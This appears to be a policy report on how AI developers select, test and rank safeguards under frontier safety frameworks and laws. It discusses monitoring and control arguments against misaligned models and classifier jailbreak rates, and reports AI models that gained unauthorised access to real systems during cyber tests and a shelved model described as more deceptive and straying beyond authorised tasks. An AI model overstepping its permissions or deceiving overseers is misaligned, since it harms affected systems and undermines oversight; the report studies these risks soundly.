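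The Copenhagen study suggests how audits could be improved. An auditor could pick a sample of model releases and compare the company's records of testing and safeguards for each with the original logs. The auditor could also try to get forbidden answers past the filters. Such an audit would need access that the companies grant or a law requires. It would show only whether the companies did what they said, which may not reduce risk. In the Indian trial, people did more of what the checklist recommended without reducing deaths.

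### When a list helps

A checklist helps most when its items are known to work and people often leave them out. Suppose that giving antibiotics on time halves the rate of wound infections. A hospital that forgets them for 70% of patients could cut its infections by about 41% by always giving them on time, while one that forgets them for 2% of patients could cut its infections by only about 2%.

Regulators should likewise expect minimum standards to help the weakest organisations, and should not use them to judge the strongest.

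The person responsible for a checklist item needs the power to act on it. State Department administrators could patch their own computers, while the nurses in Ontario had to vouch for a discussion that surgeons controlled. At an AI company, whoever must confirm that safety tests are complete should be able to delay the release if the tests aren't finished.

It is also wise to keep the checklist, which serves as a reminder, separate from the audit. Teams can use the checklist without handing it in, while someone outside the team observes a small random sample of cases. Observation takes more effort per case than counting ticked boxes, but a hospital would learn more from watching 45 operations than from 45,000 charts that all report full compliance.

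Finally, somebody has to track the harm itself wherever it is common enough to count. Hospitals can count infections and deaths, and firms can count break-ins. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the best available substitute is to test whether each control works, as mines do with their critical controls.

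## How AI developers choose safeguards under their safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own rules for catastrophic risks and publish them in safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one.

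Under a typical framework, the developer picks a risk area, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards and gather evidence that they are good enough. Senior staff then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

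Developers often can't tell from tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so they may act as soon as they can't rule it out. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels, in an unreleased model called Astra.

Thresholds save developers from guarding models that are too weak to be dangerous. They don't settle which safeguards to build first.

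### Three frameworks, one risk

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Developer | Threshold | Safeguards against misuse | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | A list, in no order | A "strong argument" that users won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
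| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe harm | Examples, from which staff choose | A residual risk assessment and a safety case | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in making known weapons | Examples, from which staff choose | A safeguards report | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

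Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access rules for trusted users who need exemptions, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, intelligence about attackers, and security controls. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the company's first version, which gives outsiders something to measure. Anthropic expects to meet the "strong argument" standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

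Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for choosing safeguards. Staff develop safeguards, test them, estimate the remaining risk and submit the result for approval. The framework gives user verification and account moderation as examples but requires neither. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of this version, calls the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

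Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), documents on a model's capabilities and safeguards form the basis for approving its release, The Decoder reports. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the safeguard sections don't commit the company to much because they set no level of assurance.

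None of the three frameworks ranks its safeguards, so they wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to spend a month on the classifiers or on user verification. The companies may well have internal priorities, but outsiders can't tell whether these are based on how much risk each safeguard removes or on how easy it is to implement.

### RAND's security levels

Developers have a tiered set of safeguards for one part of the problem, protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should be able to stop. Google DeepMind recommends one of these levels for each of its main thresholds.

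| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | With extra measures, for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | For AI that substantially speeds up AI progress |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | For AI that can replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost |
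| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | |

RAND's levels sort safeguards by the strength of the attack they are meant to stop, while the CIS implementation groups sort them mainly by difficulty and cost. A company can work through RAND's levels in order, since it makes little sense to prepare for a foreign intelligence service while a petty criminal can still get in. The safeguards within each level are unranked.

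The extra measures at what Google DeepMind calls level 2+ may include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats, and staff ready to respond at any hour. Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its list of measures, and it quotes RAND's warning that the list is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Adopting only the goals leaves room for better methods but makes it harder for an auditor to check whether the company has reached a level.

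Google DeepMind also gives two reasons for not recommending stronger security. The people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be skilled thieves, and stronger security would slow innovation. The second reason is sound, and few other parts of the frameworks acknowledge a tradeoff so openly. But the first assumes that whoever steals the model will be the one using it. A capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and then anyone could run the model without its safeguards.

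### Testing safeguards singly and together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes how its members choose and test safeguards. It sorts safeguards into five types: limiting what a model knows, training it to refuse, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and helping governments and others defend themselves. Developers generally use several types in layers. Their choices depend on the likely attackers, the resources available, how they release the model, and how much residual risk they will accept.

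The Forum says developers currently rely more on safeguards added after training than on removing dangerous knowledge. Removal makes a model less useful and may not work, because the model can sometimes infer the missing knowledge from what remains.

Developers test each safeguard alone to find its particular weaknesses. For a classifier, they measure how often it catches dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. They test combinations of safeguards through internal and external red teams, bug bounties, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. Many give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results are conservative.

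Anthropic published results for its first classifiers in early 2025. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automated attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the system by about 24%.

Whether 4.4% is low enough depends on the other safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who could try 50 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would reduce that chance to 20%. The true figures will differ because real attempts aren't independent and people can open new accounts. A test of the classifier alone would miss most of the value of account monitoring, which may not block any answers itself.

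To find the marginal risk reduction of each safeguard, a developer could run the same attacks against the full set, then repeat them with one safeguard switched off at a time. This would be a small addition to existing tests. According to the Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests and expert opinions about attackers to estimate residual risk, and to check which inputs affect the estimate most.

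### What the safety claim rests on

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, because it behaves well, or because controls would stop it from doing harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments to support the claim that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes.

Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious damage unnoticed. It then argues that severe, undetected misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that monitoring and other controls would prevent catastrophic harm.

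METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

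This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but requested only minor changes, and the conclusions stayed the same.

Better controls reduce risk less when a model is already unlikely to be capable of sabotage or disposed to try it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, a 10% chance of being disposed to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the controls. If these are independent, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Better monitoring that cut the chance of getting past the controls to 10% would lower the risk to 0.02%, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points.

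If the next model certainly has the ability, the risk under the original controls rises to 5%. The same improvement in monitoring would then remove four percentage points instead of 0.08, so its marginal risk reduction would be 50 times as large. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would need both the better monitoring and enough alignment work to cut the chance of a bad disposition from 10% to 1%.

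Developers should therefore rank these controls by what they will add to the models of the next year or two. Otherwise monitoring will rank low until it becomes essential, and a good monitoring system takes time to build. Anthropic anticipates part of this change in its policy. It allows the first safety arguments to rely heavily on models' limited capabilities, but expects later ones to include monitoring, restrictions on what models can do inside the company, code review, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive.

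The calculation treats the three probabilities as independent, which is optimistic. A more capable model may also be better at hiding a bad disposition during tests and at avoiding monitors, so one change can weaken all three protections. Anthropic lists several of these possibilities as limitations of its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Developers may soon be unable to cite their models' limited capability as evidence that risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, adds that the company's best task-based tests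 in this area had saturated, so they can no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

For chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, the safety claim already depends heavily on safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has strong biological safeguards partly because trials of how much its models help people with such weapons produced concerning results. A failure of those safeguards therefore matters more today than a failure of internal monitoring. The same blog post reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and made its assessment of this risk less favourable in retrospect. A company that relies on a classifier should test every day that it is switched on and covers all the traffic it should. This takes far less work than inventing a new safeguard, and mining companies treat their critical controls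 in the same way.

### When no affordable set is enough

Sometimes the best set of safeguards a company can afford still leaves too much risk. The company can then limit the model to vetted users, remove some of its abilities, or not release it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

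Withholding a model from release is a control like any other, with benefits and drawbacks. It prevents harm through public use even if nobody knows exactly how the model would cause it, because that harm can't happen without a release. It also means losing the revenue the model would have earned and the useful work it would have done, though in this case the next model arrived within weeks.

An unreleased model can still do harm inside the company, where staff may use it for research, and thieves can still steal its weights. A developer that withholds a model because it acts deceptively should therefore also restrict what the model can do internally.

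Competition makes it harder for developers to choose safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

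In other cases, Anthropic may justify a release partly by comparing its models with other companies' models, which it calls marginal risk analysis. In those cases, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. This analysis differs from estimating a control's marginal risk reduction, which involves a comparison with the company's own safeguards. Google DeepMind also considers whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected.

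The reasoning is sound for one company but can fail badly when a whole industry follows it. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models that together cause 100 units of expected harm a year. If one company withdraws its model, most attackers switch to another, so harm falls by only 2 while the company loses 10 in benefits. Each company therefore decides not to withdraw. If all five withdrew, harm would fall by 100 and they would lose 50 in benefits. Judging each withdrawal separately misses most of the value, as it does with an alarm and a response team. Only a rule that binds all five companies, or an agreement they trust, would achieve the full reduction in harm.

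The first company to reach a new capability level also can't excuse itself by comparison with rivals, because attackers have no equally capable model to switch to.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union legally require parts of these frameworks, but neither gives developers a ranked list of safeguards against misuse.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, and check that the safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also review the framework at least once a year and report serious safety incidents. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but a company that fails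 to follow its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the legal requirements, and said its main framework includes practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document is weaker than Anthropic's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, since the risk of fines gives a company good reason to keep its more ambitious plans in a document without legal force.

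The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models adequately. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and justify it. They choose safeguards that suit the risk and withstand attempts to defeat them, then explain the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is not acceptable, they must act, for example by restricting the model or not releasing it. The code gives examples of safeguards against misuse but leaves the choice to the developer. It is stricter on security, where it lists specific measures and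 requires a developer that leaves one out to achieve the same objective in another way.

California law could still change. Mowshowitz says a federal bill drafted by Anthropic and leaked in October 2026 would have overridden a significant amount of state law.

### A fixed minimum or proof of the result

Lawmakers could go further than either law and require the same minimum safeguards from every developer. They could also leave the choice to developers and demand proof that the risk is low.

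The best argument for a fixed minimum is that outsiders can check it. An inspector can find out in a few days whether a company limits access to its model weights and logs how staff use them, but nobody can determine even in a year whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A minimum also helps with the problem of the five companies, because none of them loses customers by paying for a safeguard that its rivals must also pay for.

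Opponents reply that a single list of safeguards encourages checklist compliance and soon becomes outdated. A list written in 2023 would not have included the classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Because models differ, a single list would also impose useless work on some developers and leave gaps at others. For example, a filter on the developer's own servers does nothing once people can download the weights and run the model themselves.

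There are two main reasons to require AI companies to prove that their safeguards achieve a given result, rather than to complete a list of safeguards. First, if a company can show that a cheaper or newer set of safeguards works just as well, there seems to be little reason for the law to forbid it. Second, a duty to prove the result continues to apply as models improve, whereas a company that has completed a list has no reason to do more.

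The proof that risk is low has been poor so far, and the company that benefits from it also writes it. METR (2026) originally found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that risk from automated research was very low. When METR investigated again in the autumn with much more access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could still share its main conclusions freely, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the argument.

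Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Requiring a small minimum set of safeguards and making developers justify their other choices seems better than doing either alone. The minimum should contain measures that are useful for almost any dangerous model and easy to inspect: a set security level for unreleased weights, logs of internal use, incident reporting, and regular tests that each safeguard works. Where possible, it should specify performance, such as the share of dangerous requests in a secret test set that a classifier must catch. Above the minimum, developers would choose their own safeguards and submit their reasoning to reviewers they don't control. The EU code's security rule, which lets companies replace a listed measure with an equally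 good one, is a practical model for revising the minimum without a new law.

This compromise may lead companies and regulators to treat the minimum as sufficient. It would also do little about risks that have no good safeguard yet.

### Revising priorities after an incident

Developers often change their frameworks. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and may update its safety cases after incidents. How often frameworks change matters less than whether the changes respond to what went wrong.

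In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had misconfigured the setup, so the models were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

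After an incident, a developer should first ask which controls could have stopped it and whether they were running. In this case, stronger cyber safeguards for public users would not have helped, because the testers had deliberately switched those safeguards off. With them off, isolation from the internet mattered far more than in normal use. A control's priority can therefore depend on the setting. A developer could require an independent check of the network connection before every test of this kind, which is probably cheaper than any change to the models.

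The developer also needs to know how often the failure has happened. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in that set while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them in a second stage. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. All four involved the same partner, which suggests that the shared cause deserved attention before the individual cases did. However, Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so it may share some of their blind spots.

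Incidents are a better guide to common failures than to catastrophes, which is one more reason to reserve budget for controls against catastrophes. Developers should also use incidents and routine tests to decide which safeguards to drop. If a year of logs and tests shows that a filter caught nothing that another safeguard would have missed, the staff who maintain it could do more good elsewhere, unless the filter is meant to stop a rare attack that didn't come up that year.
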